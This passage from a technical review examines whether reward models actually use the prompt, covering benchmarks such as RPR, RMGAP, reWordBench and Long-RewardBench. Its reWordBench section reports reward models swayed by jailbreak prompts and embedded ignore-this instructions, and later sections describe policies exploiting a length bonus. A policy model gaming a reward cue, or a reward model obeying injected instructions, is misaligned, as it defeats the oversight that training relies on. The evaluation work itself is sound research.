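Dou and colleagues also measured attention on RMB, a reward model benchmark that differs from the training data. They report that the reward model's attention to the prompt was higher on pairs it judged correctly than on pairs it got wrong. But the shares they plot for the ten segments of the prompt add up to about one in both groups, so the plot shows how attention was distributed within the prompt, not how much the prompt received in total. The first fifth of the prompt received about 26% of this attention, averaged across the layers,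 on correctly judged pairs and 17% on the others. The two groups contain different conversations, so the difference may reflect which pairs were easy. Dou and colleagues then trained a reward model, AttnRM, to attend more to relevant parts of the prompt, which tests more directly whether attention matters.

### Removing the question from mathematics problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, applied similar tests to reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step, of which the team used the final step's score. Because these scores have a fixed meaning, comparing them across prompts is more reasonable than with a Bradley-Terry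 model.

The team removed the question, replaced it with another problem's question, or changed its numbers at random. They also cut parts of the solution. In one set of tests, they sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how far each change moved the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. Removing the question moved the score least, substituting another question moved it moderately, and changing the numbers moved it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

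They then used four reward models for best-of-N sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics generated the solutions that the Skywork reward models scored, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the other two.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Correct question | Question removed | Another question |
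|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor. For the Skywork models, it lowered the result by 0.4 and 0.2 points, a handful of problems, but these models had raised the result by only 2 to 3 points with the question. The Llama outcome model raised it by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without, losing more than a quarter of its benefit. For that model, removing the question lowered the result as much as removing the first half of the solution, and slightly more than removing the second half. So their claim that the question matters less than the reasoning steps is not true of every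 model they tested.

A reward model might judge solutions well without seeing the question because a written solution usually contains much of it. A solution that begins "Janet has 16 eggs and eats 3" reveals most of the problem, and many arithmetic errors are visible without the question. All N candidates also answer the same problem, so the model can spot an error in one of them without working out what the problem was. A model that performs well without the question may still use it when it is provided.

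The tests with substituted questions show that these models do not ignore the question. A model that ignored it would rank the solutions in the same order whichever question came before them, so its results would not change. But the two Llama models lost their entire benefit, and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model kept only 0.3 points of its 3-point benefit.

Xu and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that reward models prioritise consistency over understanding, but an ideal reward model would show roughly the same drop. A correct solution to one problem is almost always a wrong answer to another, so all the candidates should score near zero, and there is no good basis for choosing among them. A solution that was correct for the original numbers is also usually wrong once the numbers change, so its score should fall sharply. The team's measure of score changes ignores direction, so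 it cannot show whether the scores moved the right way.

One of their results does support the consistency explanation. An unrelated question makes a solution at least as wrong as changed numbers do, but it changed the small Skywork model's score less. That model seems to detect a conflict between two numbers more reliably than a complete mismatch between question and solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also kept about half its benefit when given the wrong question. It is uncertain whether preference-trained reward models behave the same way, because they are not trained to give every response a low score when all of them are wrong.

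### Reversing the labels in a user's history

A reward model that uses the prompt may still use the wrong part of it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personalised reward models, which are meant to predict a particular user's preferences. The prompt contained four of the user's earlier comparisons, each with one response labelled chosen and the other rejected, followed by a new request. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, as reward models on these prompts.

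The users in all three datasets were simulated. In the simplest dataset, UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who care about following instructions and users who care about truthfulness. In the third dataset, PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models.

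To test whether the reward models used the labels, the researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the earlier comparisons and left the rest of the text unchanged. They kept a modified history only if every simulated user who fitted it would prefer the opposite response to the new request. The model should therefore change its preference, whereas a random prompt swap has no known right answer. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions that were correct before the swap.

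The models did use the earlier comparisons. On UF-P-2, including them raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, and the Llama model's from 49.6% to 99.8%. But on new requests the models reached only 53.3% and 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on other cues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked before. The set of four comparisons may have identified each training example, which let a model memorise the answer without learning what the user liked. Such a model depends heavily on the prompt, but what it has learned doesn't help with new requests.

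The low accuracy on new requests makes the 14% figure harder to interpret. The test starts from the model's correct predictions, and if a model is right only slightly more often than chance, many of those predictions are lucky. But a model that guessed at random each time would change its answer about half the time. A rate of 14% means that the predictions were stable and the labels had little influence on them.

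An explicit instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help the Qwen model. With the instruction in the prompt during both training and testing, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4. The labels did contain usable information. With the same two language models, the average share of changed predictions rose to 77.8% when the researchers used the labelled comparisons to update some of the reward model's parameters instead of placing the comparisons in the prompt. Both language models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at using labels in a prompt.

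## Benchmarks with paraphrased and preference-reversing prompts

A random prompt swap can show whether a reward model reacts to the prompt, but usually not whether it reacts correctly. Several teams avoid this problem by writing new prompts where they already know which response is better. Some prompts only reword the request, so the preferred response should stay the same, while others change the request so that the other response becomes better.

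### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance means a reward model keeps its preference when the wording of the prompt changes but the request does not. "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" and "Why is the sky blue? One sentence, please" should produce the same ranking of two responses. Sensitivity means the model changes its preference when a new request makes the other response better, for example when the user asks for a detailed explanation instead.

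A prompt-blind model gives a response the same score under every prompt, so it is perfectly invariant to paraphrasing but has no sensitivity to changes in the prompt's meaning. It would get full marks for consistency on a benchmark that contained only paraphrases.

Researchers test sensitivity to the prompt with reversal pairs. Each pair has two prompts and two responses, with a different response correct for each prompt. A prompt-blind model picks the same response both times, so it is right for exactly one prompt in every pair and its accuracy is 50%. With four prompts and four responses, each best for a different prompt, it picks the same response four times and scores 25%.

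| Measure | Prompt-blind model | Random guessing | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on reversal pairs | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both-right rate | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Flip rate on reversal pairs | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Picking the best of four responses | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Same ranking of four responses under three paraphrases | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right. The both-right rate is the share of reversal pairs on which the model is right under both prompts, and the flip rate is the share of reversal pairs on which its preference changes, correctly or not. Accuracy on reversal pairs and picking the best of four responses cannot distinguish a prompt-blind model from a random one, but the other three measures can.

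If b is the both-right rate and w is the share of pairs on which the model is wrong under both prompts, it makes the same choice twice on the remaining 1 − b − w and is right once on each of those. Its accuracy is therefore

a = b + (1 − b − w)/2,

which rearranges to b = 2a − 1 + w. Since w can't be negative, a model with 70% accuracy gets both prompts right on at least 40% of pairs. It can't exceed 70%, because every pair it gets right twice adds two correct answers.

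Agreement across paraphrases counts only changes in which response scores higher, so it misses preferences that nearly reversed. The spread of the reward gap across paraphrases, such as its standard deviation, captures these. A standard deviation of 0.5 hardly matters if the gap averages 4, but it makes the preference unreliable if the gap averages 0.3.

The spread of the raw score across prompts can be large even if the gap between two responses' scores never changes, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. The spread can also be small when the preference reverses. For example, if the scores of two responses move from 1.05 and 1.00 to 1.00 and 1.05, the preference reverses although each score changes by only 0.05.

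Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) introduce *reWordBench*, a benchmark of altered prompts and responses. They mainly measure changes in ranking but also plot changes in raw scores, which they first map to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function where necessary. This mapping adds another distortion because it shrinks equal gaps by different amounts. Scores of 5 and 3 become 0.99 and 0.95, while scores of 0.5 and −1.5 become 0.62 and 0.18. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that large shifts in the raw score could make reinforcement learning unstable. But a shift common to all responses to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although it could still add noise to training.

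### Preference-reversal data

Pitis and colleagues built one of the first datasets of such reversals, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The general idea is older, since Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study of how reward models respond to changes of meaning. Pitis and colleagues begin by observing that human annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons. They attribute part of the disagreement to missing information, which they call context, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor. Once written down, this context becomes part of the prompt.

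They divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate, c the user's actual context and ĉ the context that the model infers. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model were given the correct context, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose a user wants a short answer, and the true gap in favour of the single sentence about the sky is 2. The model would estimate 1.5 if it were given this preference, but it infers that the user wants detail and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the responses even with the correct context and 2.5 from inferring the wrong context. RPR states the context explicitly, so it mainly tests the first term.

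The dataset has more than 20,000 records. In one pair, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses economics. The context comes in two versions. A criterion is an explicit requirement for the response, such as considering the economic impact of pineapple on pizza. A scenario is a description of the user's situation, here a student preparing for a business competition.

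GPT-4 Turbo generated the data. The team aimed for clear cases, but this makes the right choice rather easy once the context is known. In a blind check of 100 samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models, and the last two models acted as judges that scored each response separately. Multifaceted Bench is another team's dataset. Its context is a system prompt, which is an instruction the developer places before the conversation.

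| Model | RPR criteria, no context | RPR criteria, with context | RPR scenarios, with context | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral CARM, 7B | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Adding a single sentence of context raised the accuracy of the two ordinary reward models from chance to about 87%, so neither is close to prompt-blind. Without context, a model tested on both halves of every pair would score exactly 50%. The reported scores differ slightly from 50%, which suggests that the team tested only one context from each pair. If so, the share of pairs that a model judges correctly in both contexts has to be estimated. For UltraRM, that share is at least 75% if the sample is representative.

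Results were much worse when the context contradicted the usual idea of a good answer. Pitis and colleagues added a sentence to prompts from Chatbot Arena to say that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. UltraRM still agreed with the original human preference 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the sentence. If it had reversed every choice, its agreement would have fallen to 22.9%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons that GPT-4 wrote, the same sentence lowered UltraRM's agreement from 88.8% to 46.7%, so the model did not ignore it everywhere.

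Another added sentence asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings. The team treats 50% agreement as ideal here, but this target is doubtful because a scalar reward model cannot rate at random, and a user who wants nonsense might reasonably prefer the worse response. Llama 3 Instruct's 28.9% agreement on Preference Bench could therefore mean that it followed the request for nonsensical responses.

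Mistral CARM, short for context-aware reward model, is Mistral RM after further training on about 34,000 records from RPR and UltraFeedback. Its RPR scores are near-perfect, but GPT-4 Turbo generated the test data in the same way as the training data. The rise from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the training carries over to other data. On ordinary comparisons without context, CARM was about as accurate as Mistral RM, scoring 83.8% against 81.8% on RewardBench and 77.2% against 77.6% on Chatbot Arena.

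The benefit depends on having the right context. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Chatbot Arena prompt without seeing which response the user had chosen, CARM scored 78.1%, slightly below Mistral RM's 79.3%. When GPT-4 saw the choice first, CARM scored 90.9% and Mistral RM 85.9%, but a context written this way may reveal which response the user chose.

### RMGAP

*RMGAP*, released in May 2026, extends the design from two responses to four. Each of its 1,097 instances contains four responses to the same basic request. Language models wrote the responses to match different levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each attribute has five levels, and any two responses to a request differ by at least eight levels in total. Given all four responses, a language model then wrote a prompt for each one that would make that response the best choice. Each prompt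 also has two paraphrases, for a total of 12 prompts per instance.

In one example, the basic request is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal response matches a prompt from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, while a longer, chatty one matches a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

The paper reports three measures. Pairwise accuracy compares the intended response with each of the other three. Best-of-N accuracy requires the model to score the intended response above all three. Ranking consistency requires the model to rank all four responses in the same order under the original prompt and both paraphrases. The table gives averages in per cent, and the first row is calculated from the definitions.

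| Reward model | How it scores | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind model | Fixed score for each response | 50.00 | 25.00 | 100.00 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar score | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability of "yes, a good response" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
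| Qwen3-235B | Grade from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grade from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

Any two responses in an instance, together with their matching prompts, form a reversal pair, so the Skywork model picks the right response for both prompts in between 40% and 70% of these pairs. When it chooses the best of four responses, its accuracy is only about a third of the way from that of a prompt-blind model to perfect.

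None of the 24 model configurations in the full results has a consistency above 61%, so none is prompt-blind. RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on best-of-four selection, about what a prompt-blind model would score. Its low consistency shows that the prompt changes its rankings, but the changes do not make the rankings fit the prompt any better.

Several columns measure something narrower than their headings suggest:

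- The safety column contains only harmless requests that sound alarming, and the team removed every instance with a standard refusal. It measures style matching, not whether a model favours safe answers.
- In the reasoning column, the responses had to pass checks for correct answers or working code. The Skywork model's lower score there, 65.85%, therefore does not mean that it failed to spot wrong answers. The paper suggests that proofs and code leave less room for differences in style.
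- The average gives the four subjects equal weight, although chat has 397 instances and safety only 222.
- A tie counts as an error. Judges that grade from 1 to 10 often give two responses the same grade, which helps explain how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 30% on pairs.

Consistency is also a strict measure, because a model can pick the right response under all three wordings and still fail by swapping the third and fourth. For the judges that rank all four responses at once, the program also shuffled the responses before each judgement. If it used a new order for each paraphrase, their very low consistency partly reflects sensitivity to that order. The comparison between 57.95% and 16.34% therefore doesn't isolate how the models handle paraphrases.

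The paper does not report how often people agree with its labels, although the team inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand. Some labels are debatable. For example, the terse definition of armed robbery leaves out the intent to steal, which one of the longer responses includes, so a lawyer who needs a precise definition might well choose the longer one. Without a human score on the same comparisons, it is unclear how much of the remaining 30% is reward model error.

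### Stated requests and implied needs

The task is easier when the prompt states what the response should do than when it describes the user's situation. Mistral RM scored 86.7% with RPR's criteria and 74.9% with its scenarios. Human agreement with the labels was only two points lower for the scenarios, so unclear labels explain little of the 12-point drop. With scenarios, the model has to infer what the user needs, which is closer to the second term of the error bound.

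Pitis and colleagues also tested user profiles, each applied to every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set for five invented users. Given the profile, Mistral RM agreed with these labels 70.7% of the time and CARM 80.3%. When GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses, it agreed with its own labels only 73.8% of the time, so the labels are less reliable than the human-checked ones. CARM scored 76.2% with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of a user's choices, compared with 52.8% with no profile.

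RMGAP's instructions for writing prompts forbid style labels such as "formal" or "concise", but the resulting prompts can still state the style in other words. One asks for "just the basics, no legal jargon" and another for a conversational tone. A real user is more likely to reveal such a need indirectly, for example by misusing a technical term.

Prompts written to fit known responses may also share vocabulary with them. In the pineapple example, the criterion mentions economic impact, and the matching response begins its argument "from an economic perspective". A reward model could choose correctly by counting related words. Neither response is a five-paragraph essay. Each is one paragraph about what the essay will explore, so the example tests whether the model can match a topic, but not whether it can weigh the topic against the rest of the request. A baseline that scored only vocabulary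 overlap would show how much of the accuracy this shortcut could explain.

### Changes to the prompt in reWordBench

reWordBench tests invariance. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench's comparisons in 28 ways that should leave the better response unchanged. Only eight of these alter the prompt alone. Five alter only the responses, and 15 alter both, including the paraphrases. When Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 falls from 91% to 75% after paraphrasing, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the new wording of the prompt.

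The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the eight changes to the prompt alone.

| Change to the prompt | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | GRM-Llama3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response placed before the request | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 58 | 92 → 83 |
| Correct response placed after the request | 91 → 83 | 87 → 58 | 92 → 73 | 92 → 86 |
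| Letters shifted by 13 | 91 → 66 | 87 → 65 | 92 → 28 | 92 → 68 |
| Letters shifted by 2 | 91 → 60 | 87 → 64 | 92 → 19 | 92 → 65 |
| Jailbreak 1 | 91 → 95 | 87 → 93 | 89 → 55 | 87 → 88 |
| Jailbreak 2 | 91 → 90 | 87 → 75 | 89 → 58 | 87 → 32 |
| Jailbreak 3 | 91 → 87 | 87 → 81 | 89 → 39 | 87 → 47 |
| Jailbreak 4 | 91 → 90 | 87 → 88 | 89 → 55 | 87 → 86 |

A model that ignores the prompt would show no change in accuracy in any row, so any change is evidence that the model uses the prompt, often badly. In the first two rows, Wu and colleagues put the correct response into the prompt and added an instruction to ignore it. URM scored 44%, below chance, when the correct response came before the request. It may have penalized the correct response for repeating text already in the conversation. Inserting the wrong response in half the cases would show whether repetition is the cause.

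Shifting the letters puts the request in a simple cipher, and the prompt explains how to decode it. This preserves the meaning only for a model that can decode the text. The published template for the two-letter shift also wrongly says that each letter moves 13 places. Most of these reward models still scored 60% to 68%, perhaps because they could judge some pairs from the responses alone. GRM-Llama3-8B fell to 28% and 19%, far below guessing, so the encoded prompts reversed many of its preferences.

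A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A reward model should still rank the refusal first. The Skywork model did so in at least 87% of cases under each of the four jailbreaks, while InternLM2 did so in 88% of cases under one and 32% under another. Sensitivity to the prompt is harmful here because the reward model responds to an instruction that it should disregard.

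To improve invariance, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but early experiments gave worse results. On RewardBench's difficult chat section, training with paraphrased responses raised accuracy on pairs altered by reWordBench from 54.1% to 57.7%, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6% to 66.4%. The average loss of accuracy from the alterations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and more than half of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on the original pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to compare three training methods on models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

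### Long prompts

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which may contain whole documents. It has 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 sets of responses to rank, drawn from tasks such as answering questions about documents and summarising them. To produce a worse response, the team often altered the prompt before giving it to a language model, by removing the document that contained the answer, cutting the text short or adding distracting material. They then used automatic measures to compare the responses with a reference answer.

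A reward model often needs the document to tell which response is right, so the benchmark tests the use of long prompts. But it contains no reversals, because each comparison has one prompt and a fixed winner. Some comparisons pair a large model's answer with a degraded answer from a smaller one, and a reward model that ignores the prompt could do well on those by recognising the better writing.

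The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on pairs by prompt length, with its RewardBench score for comparison. All the models are generative.

| Model | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 42.6 | 89.0 |
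| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.9 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long-prompt training | 65.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 73.9 | 84.3 |

A score of zero on a two-way choice can't come from ignoring the prompt, since guessing gives 50%. Tang and colleagues attribute the scores below chance to models that didn't give their verdict in the required format. Much of Con-J's improvement from 0.8% to 73.9% may therefore come from learning to use that format. Consistent with this, the same method of making training data improved two scalar reward models, which output only a number, by about two points.

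The scores of Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B rise with prompt length, but the mix of tasks also changes. The shortest prompts include many summaries and safety questions, while the longest include many questions about a single document. The rise could therefore be due to the tasks rather than the length.

The ranking scores are even harder to interpret because the paper's chance levels do not match its definition of the score. The paper gives chance levels of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% for two, three and four responses, which are the probabilities of guessing the whole order. But its appendix defines the score as the share of responses in the correct position, for which guessing would give 50%, 33.3% and 25%. The best scores for three and four responses, 23.9% and 18.3%, are above the first set of chance levels but below the second.

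### What RewardBench accuracy cannot reveal

RewardBench pairs each prompt with a correct and an incorrect response, but never includes a second prompt for which the incorrect response would be the correct one. A function that ignores the prompt could therefore, in principle, score 100%. In the mathematics section, it would only need to check the format, because Wu and colleagues found that the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen to zero, so this one also used the content.

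A benchmark can show how well a reward model uses a criterion in the prompt only if the better response isn't obvious without it. Preference Bench supplies a criterion with every comparison, but UltraRM scored 88.8% without the criterion and 91.0% with it. RPR is the better test, because adding the criterion raised the same model's score from 52.3% to 87.6%.

RM-Bench removes the advantage of length and formatting, but it can still rank models differently from a test with reversals, such as RMGAP. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats its Qwen3-8B counterpart by 16 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs but trails it by two points on RMGAP (67.99% against 69.97%). A model does better on RM-Bench when style doesn't sway its scores, whereas on RMGAP it has to give style as much weight as the prompt demands.

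## What prompt neglect does on new prompts and in policy training

A reward model that relies mainly on features of the response alone can do well on test pairs from the same source as its training data. It can stop doing well when developers apply it to new prompts, when it has to score a familiar response under a different prompt, or when a policy learns to write responses that exploit its scores.

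### How each shift breaks a cue

Suppose 80% of the users in the training data want a detailed answer, and the reward model always scores the longer response higher. It is right on 80% of pairs. A developer then uses it for a voice assistant, where the mix of prompts is different and 80% of users want a short answer. The model still scores the longer response higher, so it is right on 20% of pairs.

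A prompt and a response can also be familiar separately but new in combination. A reward model that judges a response by the question it appears to answer does well on the training data, but it fails when a user asks how to cancel a train ticket and the policy writes clear, complete instructions for changing one. Mao and colleagues argue, without measuring an error rate, that a reward model whose reward gaps depend mostly on the responses will misjudge such combinations, and that unseen prompts and responses will make the problem worse.

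Optimisation can make a cue unreliable even on prompts from the training set, because it changes the responses. For example, longer answers may have been preferred in the training data because they contained more information, but a policy can add words without adding information and still get a higher score.

Lower accuracy after any of these shifts doesn't show that neglect is the cause, because a reward model that uses every prompt properly can still fail on an unfamiliar subject. To show that it is, researchers would have to change only how much the reward model uses the prompt and find that the errors change too. The experiments that come closest change the training data or the reward instead.

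### Shortcuts from the way a dataset was collected

Verhoeven and colleagues' study of memorisation includes a mild version of the first shift. They held out every pair from some users, so the unseen pairs came from new people with new prompts, although the same project had collected them and the training pairs.

The responses in PRISM come from 21 language models. The reward models favoured some of these language models over others, and their preferences broadly matched people's, so a language model's style was a useful cue on average. The cue failed when a user rejected a response from a usually favoured language model. Such cases lowered performance moderately on pairs that the reward models had trained on, and much more on unseen pairs. The reward models had apparently memorised the exceptions in their training data and relied on the language model's style for everything else.

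The reward models also judged unseen pairs well when the chosen response was the longer or more complex one, but had to memorise the pairs where it was not. Among the PRISM pairs that they got right only after training on them, the chosen response was typically brief, sometimes a single word. Their preference for responses that complied with the request carried over to new pairs too, but they mostly had to memorise the pairs in which the user preferred a refusal.

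The shortcut in COMMUNITY was different. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that almost all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. If the users' prompts revealed which wave they belonged to, as the team suspects, the reward models were using the prompt as a shortcut, so their failure on new users was not due to prompt neglect.

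The paper concludes that this kind of training produces reward models that cannot yet judge quality when it depends on context. Its experiments do not test this directly, because they never change the prompt while keeping the same two responses. Verhoeven and colleagues say that a causal claim would require controlled edits to the reward model's internal representations. They also estimated performance on each unseen pair from only five reward models.

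In PRISM, the first turn of each conversation compares responses from different language models, while later turns compare two responses from the same model. The reward models did worse when one model had written both responses, but those pairs also come later in the conversation and have longer prompts, which could explain the drop. If they did worse because style no longer helped tell the responses apart, the finding matters for policy training, where every candidate response comes from the same policy. A reward model that had learned to recognise the style of stronger models would then have little basis for ranking the candidates.

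### Two controlled experiments on SHP

Mao and colleagues deliberately changed the training data, which allows firmer conclusions about cause. They built two datasets from SHP and used them to train reward models, starting from LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared ordinary training with prioritised training, which postpones pairs whose prompt-free gap strongly favours the chosen response. They tested the models on RewardBench, where both the prompts and the responses were new to them.

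The length-biased dataset contains every SHP pair in which the chosen response was longer, plus a quarter as many in which it was not. The chosen response is therefore longer in 80% of the pairs.

For the dataset with reversed pairs, they took a random half of the SHP data and made a copy of each pair with an instruction added to the prompt and the label reversed. If the originally chosen response was the longer one, the added instruction asked for a response "as short as possible". Otherwise, it asked for one as long as possible.

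The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs. The figures after ± are standard deviations, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points for the individual sections.

| Training data | Training method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 ± 1.0 |
| Length-biased | Prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 ± 1.1 |
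| With reversed pairs | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 ± 1.3 |
| Original pairs only | Ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 ± 0.9 |
| With reversed pairs | Prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

(The four section scores in the last row average 51.3, slightly below the 51.6 that the paper reports.)

These are weak reward models. On difficult chat and safety, all five versions score below the 50% that guessing would get, so they tend to prefer the wrong kind of response. The differences between rows show the direction of an effect in a small model but are weak evidence of its size in a large one.

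#### The length-biased data

With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew much faster than the prompt-related gap on pairs where the longer response was preferred. On the other pairs, the prompt-free gap shifted in favour of the rejected response. This pattern is consistent with a growing preference for length. Prioritised training raised the RewardBench average by 5.2 points, mostly through better results on chat and safety.

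The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs affects accuracy on new prompts. It is less clear that the added length bias caused the low score, because there was no matching run on unbiased data. The closest comparison is the other experiment's run on the original SHP pairs, which averaged 52.0. That is only 1.4 points above ordinary training on the length-biased data and 3.8 points below prioritised training. The comparison is rough because the datasets may differ in size, but it suggests that prioritised training did more than undo the added bias.

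A reward model with a length bias may still take a prompt's request for brevity into account, so length bias is not the same as prompt neglect. The length-biased dataset does not test whether the model responds to such requests.

#### The reversed pairs

The reversed pairs are a more direct test of prompt neglect because the same two responses appear under two prompts with opposite labels, and a score that ignores the prompt cannot fit both. RewardBench is not built around these two instructions, so a model that distinguished the two situations should have lost little or nothing on it by training on the copies.

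With ordinary training, the average fell from 52.0 on the original pairs to 46.4, and more than half of that loss came from reasoning. Mao and colleagues report that the prompt-free part of the reward strongly favored the responses that people had originally rejected. The reward model had apparently applied the reversed preference to prompts without the instruction, which is prompt neglect in the strict sense.

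The result is surprising in one respect, because the ordinary loss heavily penalises a model that ranks both halves of a reversed pair the same way. Mao and colleagues attribute it to how easy the copies are to learn. A simple rule about length always gives the right label for a copy, whereas the original labels reflect people's more complicated preferences. They add that a model could infer the copies' labels from length alone, which is only roughly true because the instruction determines whether the longer or shorter response is preferred. But if the chosen response in SHP was usually the longer one, always preferring the shorter response would give the right label for most of the copies.

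This result is the best evidence, among those on reward model accuracy, that neglect causes errors on new prompts. Mao and colleagues controlled what they added to the data, compared against a run without it, and used the measured split of the reward to tie the loss of accuracy to the prompt-free part. Prioritised training recovered nearly all of the loss, but Mao and colleagues say that it favours the original pairs over the copies. A reward model that had hardly learned from the copies would also score close to 52.0, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the model learned from them. Their plots suggest that it did, since both kinds of pair ended up with mostly positive prompt-related gaps. A more direct check would be to show the trained model held-out pairs under both prompts and count how often it gets both right.

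### Policies trained on a length bonus

In policy training, a small bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to write either, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gap is a preference of 55% to 45%, which hardly affects the loss. But the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their scores and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy writes the longer answer e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the shorter one. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves toward it.

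*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used that value of β to study how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within the groups.

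They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula,

R(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|,

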